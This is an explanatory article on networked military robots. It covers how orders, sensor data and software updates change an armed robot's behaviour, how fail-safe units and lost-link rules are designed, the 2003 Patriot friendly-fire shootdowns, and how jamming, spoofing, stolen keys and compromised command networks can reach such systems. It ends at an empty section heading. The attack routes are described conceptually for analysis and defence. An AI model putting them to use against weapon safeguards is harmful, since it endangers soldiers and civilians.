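# Networked Military Robots and the Risk That Outside Data Change Their Behaviour

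## What a networked military robot is and how its behaviour can change

A networked military robot is an uncrewed vehicle, aircraft, boat or gun mount that carries its own sensors and computer and exchanges data with people and other machines, usually by radio. Armies use them to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, keep watch over ground and, increasingly, shoot. The network lets a commander direct a robot from a safe distance, call it back, and keep its maps and target information current. It also allows messages, data and software from outside to change how the robot behaves, and some of these may come from an enemy or from someone on the robot's own side who has made a mistake.

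In an invented example, six ground robots guard an ammunition depot at night. Each is a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun and its own fail-safe unit, and all six share one radio network with a control room a few kilometres away. The scenario is plausible. Young and Kott (2016) proposed in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* that a platoon could leave three to five small robots and some fixed sensors to secure a building it had just cleared, so that all the soldiers could move on. Amir (2026) reported in *Not 300 but almost* that a single remotely operated Ukrainian robot had held a front-line position for 45 days.

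### The parts of the system

The robot's sensors are cameras, thermal imagers, laser rangefinders, microphones that pick up gunshots, and a satellite receiver that gives its position. All of them have weaknesses. Young and Kott describe a small laser scanner that works well indoors but worse in bright sun, and warn that an intelligent adversary could easily fool simple acoustic sensors.

The onboard computer turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers write part of its software line by line, including rules such as "stay inside this boundary" and "stop if the battery runs low". Another part, usually the part that recognises things in images, is a trained model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A program sets these values during training. It gives the model example images for which people have supplied the right answers, measures the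 error in the outputs, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The adjustments stop once the model is in use, unless the designers allow onboard learning, in which the deployed system keeps adjusting its own parameters. The model uses its parameters to turn an image into a label and a score, such as "armed person, 0.93". The score for "armed person" tended to be high on training images of armed people, but it does not guarantee that the label is right, and engineers mostly find out how it behaves on other images by testing.

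The weapon release is the last control before the gun fires. In the depot robots, it is a circuit that stays open until an operator has armed the weapon and the computer then sends a fire signal.

The radio links each robot to the command network. This network is part of command and control (C2), the people, procedures and networks through which commanders direct forces and receive reports. One such network, Ukraine's Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and allied intelligence, as well as reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Much of the data that reaches a screen on such a network, or could reach a robot, originates outside the army.

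A firewall sits where one network meets another. It checks each message against rules about the sender, the destination and the type of traffic, and drops any message the rules do not allow. A firewall at the depot can block orders to robot 4 from a stranger's laptop, but it will not block a wrong target list from a permitted sender.

The last part is the fail-safe unit, which puts the robot into a safe state when something goes wrong or a recall order arrives. In the depot robots, it is a small, separate circuit board that can cut power to the weapon release and apply the brakes. It acts if the main computer stops responding or the control room sends a recall over the shared radio.

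### One order out, one report back

At 02:10 the depot commander wants robot 4 to watch the north gate and hold its fire. Instead of steering it there, she picks a stored plan from a list and fills in the blanks. Young and Kott call this the playbook approach; the alternative they describe is to give each robot its own task, one after another. The console turns her choice into a short message containing the robot's number, the plan ("watch"), the place ("north gate"), the weapon setting ("hold"), the time and a message number. It also encrypts the message and attaches a digital signature, a code that only someone with the right secret key can produce.

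Robot 4's radio receives the message and passes it to the onboard computer. The computer checks the address, the signature, and whether the message number is newer than the last one, so that the robot does not carry out an old order again. If all three checks pass, the computer finds the north gate on its map and plans a route, and the robot drives there.

A genuine order can send a robot to the wrong place even with no enemy involved. Young and Kott point out that a person might tell the squad to watch "a shed in the back", while the robots hold a map of shapes and distances that may not show the shed yet.

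The robot also sends reports back to the commander. At 02:14 its thermal camera captures a figure near the gate, and the model labels it "armed person" with a score of 0.87. The computer works out the figure's location using the robot's own position from the satellite receiver and the distance from the rangefinder. It sends the label, score, location, time, battery level and weapon status. Software on the command network then draws a dot on the commander's map. She doesn't see the score or the blurry image unless she asks for more than the dot.

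The network also copies the report to the other five robots, and robot 5 turns its camera in response, so robot 4's output has become robot 5's input. If robot 4's position was off by 40 metres, the dot is off by the same amount for everybody.

### Who selects the target

The same gun could fire under several arrangements. The usual terms for them come from the US Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The simplest is remote control. The directive defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator somewhere else actively controls. At the depot, a person in the control room watches robot 4's video, aims and fires.

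Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition also covers supervised weapons, whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", because the weapon still selects targets and fires by itself.

The department also has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, which is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and rank those targets, and even time the shot. The definition of a specific group is fairly narrow, covering a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. If the depot commander marks two intruders on her screen and orders robot 4 to fire at them, robot 4 is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. If she instead orders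 all six robots to fire at any armed person who crosses the fence after midnight, she has chosen only a class of target and left the robots to select the individuals, so all six are working as autonomous weapon systems. A single message can therefore move a robot from one category to the other without any change to its hardware.

Usage outside the directive is looser. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that people routinely conflate the directive's categories, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. CSIS wants a wider definition that also covers the software that assigns targets to many machines. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered an update of the directive within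 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, but no revised text seems to be public, so the 2023 wording is the one to use.

### Three routes to a change in behaviour

It helps to write the robot's behaviour as a function:

action = *f*(command, data; software)

"Software" here means the ordinary code and the model's parameters. If all three terms stay the same, the robot will do more or less the same thing each time, but its action may change if any one of them changes.

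The obvious way to change the robots' behaviour is to send them a new command. If the commander replaces "hold" with "fire on armed persons inside the fence", the robots act differently even though their code has not changed. If a tired operator clicks the wrong plan, the resulting message is signed and just as valid as one from a careful operator.

New data can change a robot's action without anyone logging in to a system or changing the robot's order or software. Suppose a friendly unit arrives at the depot in uniforms that were not in the training images, and the model outputs "armed intruder" with a high score. Or suppose someone outside the fence uses spoofing, which means sending false signals that the receiver accepts as real, to imitate satellite signals. Robot 4's calculated position shifts by 60 metres, and it now treats the public road as part of the area it guards.

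A change to the software or the model can also alter a robot's behaviour. Suppose the depot robots treat a figure as a target only when its score reaches 0.90. Last week they missed a real intruder, so the maintenance team reasonably sends an update that lowers the threshold to 0.80, without retraining anything. The figure at the north gate scored 0.87. On Monday the robots responded to that score by putting a dot on a map, but on Tuesday, under the midnight order, the same score from the same camera would lead them to open fire.

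None of these cases needed a breach, meaning unauthorised access to a system or network. But an intruder could also use each route, by sending orders from a stolen account, editing the target list on a command server, or inserting altered code into an update. The routes overlap slightly, since a target list arrives as data but works much like an order.

The Department of Defense's list of what can make these weapons fail has the same mixture of causes. It includes enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain, which usually involve an intruder gaining access. Jamming (drowning a radio signal in noise), spoofing and decoys are also hostile but work from outside. The other causes include human error, coding errors, malfunctions, degraded communications and unanticipated battlefield situations. These can occur without an enemy doing anything to the robot. A better firewall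 would help with only some of the causes on the list, and probably not most of them.

### How far connected, armed autonomy had come by late 2026

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it concerns transport. *Robots at work*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts more than 25,000 ground-robot missions in August 2026 and about 112,000 between January and early September, all of them logistics or evacuation missions logged in Delta. *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, from UA.News, gives 31,398 for October. The number of armed missions is less clear. The ministry's earlier release, *Over 7,000 missions in January*, describes that month's total as "combat and logistics" missions, but the later count lists 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions for the same month.

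Armed ground robots have fought in Ukraine. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan) describes an early experiment near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, when Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and small aerial drones, and some of the robots fired machine guns. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a more recent action in which operators used two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad. Such attacks can also fail. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported in November that Russian drones defeated the 28 robots, which had no soldiers alongside them.

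In Noone's account, people with controllers killed the squad, and human remote control still seems to be the norm. CSIS calls the continuous link to an operator the critical weakness of today's drones and ground robots, and estimates that it takes three to six people to hit one target with one small attack drone.

Military robots have gained autonomy piecemeal. UA.News reports a Ukrainian unit's claim to the world's first combat mission in which a ground robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, and the achievement was in navigation, not choosing targets. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes detection software from the Ukrainian company DevDroid that helps operators spot people at longer range.

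Whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous robot depends on the definition. CSIS states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later in the same paper it states that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The first statement seems to be about a machine that can take a goal and plan its entire mission. A drone that flies a pre-programmed route and picks one target at the end would meet the directive's much less demanding definition.

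That may have happened in July 2026, when a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece, relays New York Times reporting that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the area. According to Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage, software on an onboard Nvidia computer selected the object it struck. This account is second-hand and relies on an inference from debris, so it is open to some doubt. If it is right, the drone was autonomous and barely connected, since it could operate without any parts for remote piloting, whereas the Ukrainian ground robots are connected and, as far as these reports go, leave the choice of target to people. The depot robots under the midnight order would be both autonomous and connected, and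 none of these accounts describes a ground robot like that in service.

Militaries plan to go well beyond this. Mint's *Unmanned frontline* reports that Ukraine's Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026. It also cites Reuters' caution that human infantry will still be necessary because the systems' mobility and production are limited. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command does not exist yet, despite The Straits Times' headline, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for an initial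 capability. Vincent reports that the command needs authorisation from Congress, but a law firm writes in the National Law Review that the president can set it up under existing law, though the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The firm also reports that the US Army has orders to speed up autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (artillery and missile strikes) for fielding by fiscal year 2028.

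## Why a fail-safe unit would be connected to a network

A fail-safe unit does not need a radio. The builders of the depot robots could have sealed a clock, a few sensors and a power cut-off in a metal box, and nobody could have changed its settings remotely. In the example, they instead put the unit on the same radio network as everything else. They had decent reasons to do this, but those reasons are much stronger for some of the unit's functions than for others.

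### The information each function needs

Recall requires a link because commanders usually recall a robot for reasons its sensors can't detect, such as a ceasefire that starts at midnight or a friendly patrol returning early through the wrong gate. For recall to work after the main computer has crashed, the order must also be able to reach the fail-safe unit without passing through that computer.

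A time limit needs only a clock. If the crew sets the unit to cut power to the weapon at 06:00, an ordinary quartz clock will do it to within a few seconds, with no message from anyone. The commander needs a link only if she wants to change the time later. (Many devices set their clocks from satellite signals, though, and a unit that does this is using external data after all.)

An area limit needs a boundary and the robot's current position. The crew can store the boundary in advance, but the position is harder to get. A satellite receiver gives it to within a few metres, but the signal comes from outside and somebody may spoof it. The robot can instead start from a known point and add up its movements, using data from its tracks and motion sensors. This needs no outside signal, but the errors build up. With an error of 1% of the distance driven, the calculated position could be 50 metres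 out after five kilometres of patrolling, enough to put the robot on the wrong side of the depot fence.

The information a unit needs to veto firing depends on the rule. "Never fire with the maintenance hatch open" requires only a switch on the hatch. "Never fire within 50 metres of a friendly soldier" requires the soldiers' current positions, since a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 metres in half a minute. "Never fire at a clinic" requires a list of clinics that somebody keeps up to date.

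Self-disabling means making the weapon permanently unusable, for instance by erasing its secret keys and burning out the firing circuit, so that an enemy who captures the robot can't use it. A switch under the lid can detect that somebody has opened the case, but it gives the same signal whether that person is an enemy soldier or a mechanic who forgot a step. A person in the control room can often tell the difference, which is the argument for sending the order remotely. However, an enemy would very much like to forge that order, because nobody can undo it from the control room.

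A sealed unit could therefore handle the time limit, a rough area limit, the simpler vetoes and the response to tampering. The network link is strictly necessary only for recall and for vetoes that depend on where other people are.

### What else would use the link

Some of the information a fail-safe unit uses goes out of date after the robot leaves the workshop. Suppose an aid group opens a clinic on Thursday in a warehouse 300 metres from the depot, so Monday's list of protected sites doesn't include it. A soldier with a cable could update all six robots in an hour, but an army with several hundred robots along a front can't do that every day, and each visit sends a person to a place where the robot was meant to replace them. The positions of friendly forces change far too quickly to update by cable.

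Keys and software can also need replacing at short notice. The unit uses a stored key to check that a recall came from the control room. If an enemy steals the control room's secret key, every robot quickly needs a new key to check against. The software needs an equally quick repair if engineers find a fault in the fail-safe unit, such as a timer that restarts from zero at midnight. Leaving a known fault in place until the next workshop visit is a risk, but the link used for repairs can also deliver a bad update.

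A fail-safe unit might also be connected so that it can send out health reports. The unit may sit unused for months, and a cut-off switch that has stuck shut looks just like a working one until somebody needs it. If the unit tested itself every night and reported the result, the commander would know which robots she couldn't stop. But sending reports requires only a transmitter, so they are not a reason to let outside messages in.

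Convenience probably matters as much as any of these reasons, because the robot already has a radio. AFCEA's *Future Robots Will Be Easy on Soldiers, Tough on Foes*, an older article from an association of military communications specialists, describes the US Army's plans for robotic combat vehicles. Daniel Duvak, who led the Army's work on their radios, expected them to need "pretty hefty communications links" to carry control signals to the robot and video back. His colleagues wanted the robots to send an alert when they crossed a phase line, a line on the map that commanders use to control movement. A separate radio for the fail-safe unit would mean another antenna, more power and another frequency to protect, so a designer short of time and money will be tempted to use the existing link.

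The link has a drawback even if no enemy ever interferes with it. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of research workshops, warned that coordination between an autonomous system and its operator may add new failures that affect safety. At the depot, somebody would have to send the right list to the right robots and notice when one had not received it.

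### Two designs from rocket and missile ranges

Engineers at test ranges face a similar problem. If a rocket turns towards a town, a person or a device has to end its flight, even if much of the rocket has failed. The main US ranges share a set of rules for this, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). A flight termination system may shut down the engines, break up the propellant, or move an aircraft's control surfaces into a position that prevents it from gliding.

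In a command termination system, a safety officer on the ground sends an "arm" command by radio, followed by a "terminate" command. The receiver on board ignores "terminate" unless a valid "arm" has come first. The council requires the signal to be at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about sixteen times the power, in 95% of the directions around the vehicle. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and its effect. Nobody can cancel a termination once it has begun. The officer also has to know where the rocket is, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts tracking equipment as half of a flight safety system and the termination equipment as the other half, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

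An autonomous flight termination system does the officer's job on board the vehicle. Before launch, engineers program it with limits on where the vehicle may go and how it may behave. During the flight, a computer compares the vehicle's position and motion with those limits. It ends the flight without an order from anyone if the vehicle exceeds a limit, behaves erratically or starts to break apart.

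This design still uses outside data. The council requires at least two independent tracking sources, with no gap in tracking longer than three seconds. One source can be an inertial navigation system, which measures the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, and a satellite receiver is an obvious choice for another. The autonomous design may replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

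The autonomous design works because its task is narrow. A computer can determine whether a rocket has crossed a line by comparing its position with a map, and the map is unlikely to change during a flight that lasts minutes. The depot robots could use the same method to enforce their area limit, but not for recall, because no map or motion sensor can detect a ceasefire.

For both designs, engineers must show with 95% confidence that the system's reliability is at least 0.999, or roughly 999 successes in 1,000 uses. Showing this by testing the complete system would be slow, because it would take 2,995 tests without a failure. If the true reliability were exactly 0.999, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. The council instead treats the requirement as met when a system follows its design rules and passes its component tests and pre-flight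 checks.

Older FAA rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), applied the 0.999 figure separately to the onboard system and to the ground system that sends the command. If each works 999 times in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both work together about 998 times in 1,000. Relying on a radio command therefore roughly doubles the chance of failure, because either system can fail. All these figures are for predicted conditions on a friendly range, so they can't be assumed to hold on a battlefield where someone is trying to block the signal.

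### When the radio goes quiet

Range engineers also have to decide what should happen when a vehicle stops receiving valid messages from its controllers. The council's standard includes a timer that makes the receiver arm and terminate by itself if a steady tone or stream of messages is missing for longer than a set time. To avoid needless terminations, engineers can wire two receivers together so that neither acts until both have detected a fault. The council still accepts some accidental terminations if the range's customer accepts the risk to the mission, works out how likely it is and shows that people remain protected. If an uncrewed aircraft with an autopilot loses its dedicated termination link, it must stay inside the area that the range has evacuated.

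On a range, then, a robot that loses its signal is usually set to stop. This is sensible, because the loss is normally one wrecked test vehicle on empty ground. At the depot, the same setting lets an enemy with a jammer disarm all six robots and walk in through the gate. But if the robots are set to continue without a signal, the jammer also blocks the commander's recall, and those under the midnight order go on shooting at armed people inside the fence after the commander has tried to call them off.

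Better software does not solve this problem. When a jammer blocks every message, the robots receive only noise, whether the commander wants them to carry on or has sent a recall. If their cameras also show the same scene in both cases, they will act the same way, and in one case that will be wrong.

A designer can only choose which mistake to make more often. Let *q* be the probability that the commander wants the robots to stop, given that the link is silent. Let *H* be the harm if they carry on against her wishes, and *L* the loss if they stop needlessly. Stopping is the better rule when

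*qH* > (1 − *q*)*L*

If *H* is twenty times *L*, stopping is better whenever *q* is above 1/21, or about 5%. I expect most disagreement about lost-link rules to be about *H* and *L*, which vary a lot with the task.

A supply robot that halts on a road is delayed by an hour, but if the robotic guns defending a depot halt during an assault, the depot may be lost. The robots could keep watching while they hold their fire, which makes a mistaken stop less harmful but still leaves the depot without its guns.

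Even without an enemy, a stop rule produces false stops, because radios drop messages. Suppose the control room sends each robot one short "still here" message a second, and the fail-safe unit cuts power to the weapon after ten losses in a row. Let *p* be the chance of losing any one message, and assume for now that losses are independent, so that losing one message makes the next no more likely to go missing. A false stop happens when one message arrives and the next ten do not. The chance of such a run starting at any given second is (1 − *p*) × *p*¹⁰, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so

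false stops per hour ≈ 3,600 × (1 − *p*) × *p*¹⁰

At 30% loss, this gives about one false stop per robot every 67 hours. Doubling the loss rate to 60% makes false stops nearly 600 times as frequent, or about one every seven minutes.

The commander could ask for a longer timer. If the unit waits for twenty losses instead of ten, false stops at 60% loss drop to about one every 19 hours. But the robots would then run for twenty seconds after a real loss of control, and a machine gun can fire 200 rounds in that time.

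These numbers depend heavily on message losses being independent, and under jamming they are not. Nearly every message is lost while a jammer is on and very few are lost while it is off, so after one loss the next is much more likely. Hills and buildings have the same effect on a robot that drives behind them.

If a robot still loses 30% of its messages, but in bad patches that last 20 seconds on average, an hour contains 54 patches (54 × 20 seconds is 30% of an hour). If each loss has a 95% chance of being followed by another, about 63% of the patches run to ten losses or more. That makes about 34 false stops an hour instead of 0.015 at the same average loss rate, so a test that records only the average would not detect the difference.

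An enemy can also choose when messages are lost. Ten seconds of continuous jamming is enough to stop the robots, even if they lose less than 1% of their messages over the whole hour. Because all six share one network, they will probably stop together, which independent losses would almost never cause. The radios in AFCEA's article make jamming harder by using several antennas to direct transmissions towards friendly troops and cancel some interference. This should reduce the losses, but someone still has to decide how the robots should respond when messages stop arriving.

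### What happened when satellite links failed

A link can also fail without jamming. PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026) reports that a partial shutdown of Starshield on 14 October 2026 hampered communications within the Ukrainian military. Some Ukrainian units control drones through Starshield, a satellite network that the Pentagon funds and Elon Musk's SpaceX operates.

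NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, which relays New York Times reporting, gives the account of a commander named Oleh, whose drones were on their way to Russian targets when their video feeds stopped and many fell from the sky. He estimated that he lost more than $1 million worth of drones, and his units stopped almost all operations for three days. Ukrainian officials said drones at first lost their connection at speeds as low as 40 miles per hour. Service later improved, but drones could still lose their connection above 100 miles per hour. Brigadier General Andriy Biletsky said they had previously flown at up to 250 because nobody had enforced the official limit of 100.

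The cause is disputed. Ukrainian officials feared that Washington was punishing Kyiv for attacks on Russian oil refineries. A White House official denied that anything had changed, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that a slowdown had "sort of happened". The details of the losses come from one commander, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. But none of the explanations involves Russian jamming. If the Ukrainian account of the speed limit is right, a setting on a friendly network was enough to bring down drones in flight.

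The US Navy had a milder version of the same experience. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports, based on internal Navy documents, that an outage of Starlink, SpaceX's commercial network, left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour during a test. heise's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates the outage to 18 August 2025. Tests that April had already shown that Starlink performed poorly when operators controlled several vehicles at once, so a link that works for one robot may fail for a group. Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere still outweigh the risk of an outage.

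Drifting is fairly close to a safe state for a boat in calm water. A drone in the air has no similar state, because if it stops flying, it comes down on whatever is below. The depot robots are more like the boats, since they can brake and cut power to their guns, but a robot that stops during a battle may soon be destroyed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The strongest evidence for connecting weapons comes from accidents in which crews lacked information that somebody else had. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Communications played a very different part in each case, though people often cite both as failures of automation.

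On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery also sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer with a code, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

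The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Royal Air Force board of inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them identify the Tornado as friendly, and listed the battery's isolated operation as a contributory factor. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board believed the missing voice and data links might have made those codes harder to obtain.

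The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, also concludes that the crew would have been more likely to override the automatic classification if they had known that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's IFF was working. Other Patriot batteries were isolated too. MIT Technology Review reports that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft.

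Still, isolation was one of eight contributory factors the board listed. The others were the Patriot's very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's IFF procedures, a fault in the Tornado's own IFF, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew. The board concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. US Central Command, in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), also blamed the IFF failure for the misidentification. A working link would probably have improved the Tornado's chances, but the official findings do not show that the missing link alone caused the accident.

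Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot even though the links were working. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. Two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence command centre, which wrongly marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery detected the jet, also mistook it for a missile, and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

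Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. It also left open whether chronic problems with the upgraded Patriot had contributed, a question Riggs (2004) had raised ten months earlier in the television investigation *Blue On Blue*.

The false tracks were persuasive because each report seemed to confirm the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a battery mistakes a friendly jet for a missile once in 100 times. If two batteries' errors were independent, both would make the mistake only once in 10,000 times, and a second report would be strong evidence of a real missile. But two batteries of the same design, tracking the same jet, may well make the same mistake. If the second makes it in half the cases where the first does, both are wrong once in 200 times. The lost-link figures looked reassuring because they relied on the same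 false assumption of independence.

A link could have provided a reason not to fire on the Tornado, but the reasons to fire on the F/A-18 came over a link. This supports a fairly narrow case for connecting a fail-safe unit, in which outside messages can prevent it from firing but never allow it to fire. Recalling the robots, adding a clinic to the protected list and reporting a friendly soldier's position all fit this rule. An enemy could still leave the depot undefended by forging such messages, which is one reason for the control room to sign them. Removing a clinic from the list or extending the time limit would break the rule, because either change lets the robots fire when they otherwise could not. A software update is harder to classify because it could change the rule itself.

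## How attackers reach the system through links, maintenance and suppliers

Firewalls and digital signatures are the usual protection against forged orders, and the depot robots have both. These defences help much less against an intruder who takes over something the network already trusts, such as the commander's console, a mechanic's laptop or a supplier's software.

### What a firewall lets through

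The depot's firewall might have three rules. The first lets the control room send orders to the robots, the second lets the robots send reports back, and the third drops everything else. The firewall checks each message against the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Some firewalls also inspect a message's contents, but they can't do this for an encrypted message without the key.

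*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that nobody can write a rule for every situation, so attackers look for cases the rules don't cover. They may disguise where their traffic comes from or rely on someone inside the network to open a harmful email.

Even when the depot's firewall works correctly, it lets through an order from the control room no matter who is sitting at the console. It also lets through a map file that triggers a fault in the program that opens it.

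Attackers can still have routes into a system that has no direct internet connection. Engineers call such a system "air-gapped", but people carry data to it on USB sticks and discs. Its radio and radar receivers also take in signals, and it may depend on other equipment, such as an electrical system, that is connected to the internet. GAO said that weapons have more ways in than their owners may realise. Several programme officials had told it that weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection.

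In 1988, the US Navy researcher Gage argued in *Security Considerations for Autonomous Robots* that during a mission, an enemy who had not physically broken into a robot could reach its processor only through its sensors, moving parts or communications. Before the mission, though, somebody could hide harmful code in the software. A robot that accepts updates by radio loses some of the protection Gage described, because new code can reach its processor in the field.

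### The radio link

Someone with a receiver near the robots can detect and count their transmissions even if encryption hides the contents. A burst of traffic suggests that the robots have seen something. With a transmitter, the same person can jam the link. Getting the robots to accept a false order is much harder, because they reject altered messages that fail the signature check and replayed messages that carry an old message number. But if the designers left out these checks, or an enemy has stolen the key, an intruder could change "hold" to "fire".

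The fail-safe unit uses the same radio, so jamming also blocks a recall. Giving the unit its own key would help a little, since someone who stole the key for ordinary orders still couldn't forge messages to the unit.

Australian researchers and the US Army Futures Command have tested a way to detect man-in-the-middle attacks on robots, in which an intruder gets between two communicating parties and interferes with the data passing between them. The team staged the attack on a replica of a US Army ground vehicle and trained a neural network to recognise its signature. University of South Australia (2023) reports that the system was 99% successful in preventing the attack, with a false-positive rate below 2%.

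These rates are less reassuring when attacks are rare. Suppose the detector checks each depot robot once a minute and raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless checks. Six robots need 8,640 checks a day, which would produce about 173 false alarms. If one check in 10,000 coincides with a real attack and the detector catches 99% of those, the share of alarms that are genuine is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.5%

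So only about one alarm in 200 would be real. The checking interval and attack rate are invented, and the true false-alarm rate could be well under 2%. Still, a designer couldn't sensibly let every alarm from this detector trigger the fail-safe unit and stop the robots. The detector had also learned the signature of one kind of attack, so we can't infer from its 99% how well it would handle a different kind.

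### The command network

An intruder on the command network can see much more than an outsider can, including every robot's position, the stored plans and the video. They can also delete orders before the radio sends them. If they control the console that holds the signing key, they can send orders that pass every check, because a signature shows only which key signed a message, not who used it.

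Recalls come from the same control room, so an intruder there could also interfere with the fail-safe unit by holding back a recall or sending a false one. If the unit accepts outside messages only when they restrict firing, the intruder can't use the console to loosen its limits. They could still order the robots to shoot at anyone inside the fence before 06:00, because the existing limits allow it.

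The US Army's new Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) network gives commanders, soldiers, vehicles and sensors shared data in real time. The company Anduril says soldiers used it to fire 26 live howitzer missions in an exercise. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025), a Reuters story, describes a security memo written on 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype. He found that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought the Army should treat the system as "very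 high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain "persistent undetectable access".

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Its partner Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*), and its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the service had worked with the developer on them (Collins, 2025).

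These replies are compatible with the memo. Chiulli was describing an early prototype, and a security review is supposed to find faults before soldiers depend on a system. A vulnerability is also not the same as a break-in, and some of the 200 may be harmless. But none of the replies includes a new count, so outsiders cannot verify the improvement.

The Army has since expanded the programme. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that Anduril would lead work on the network's common data layer, with Palantir as its partner. *Army leaders*, an official U.S. Army account, describes exercises in which soldiers stress-tested the system in "contested environments".

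Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said they scan and review the code of every application before it enters the system, and the scans continue while soldiers use the software. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected strange behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for a compromise. These safeguards are a real advance on a prototype that kept no log of its users. But quarantining an application also stops whatever it was doing, so if it relayed recalls, the quarantine would block them just as an attacker might.

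Axios also reports that connectivity problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, and that others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets.

The Army's WIN-T Increment 2 network had similar problems long before NGC2. Fortune (2016) reported that Pentagon testers had found continuing vulnerabilities in it and had warned of a risk to the entire defence network because so many systems were interconnected.

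### Maintenance equipment and updates

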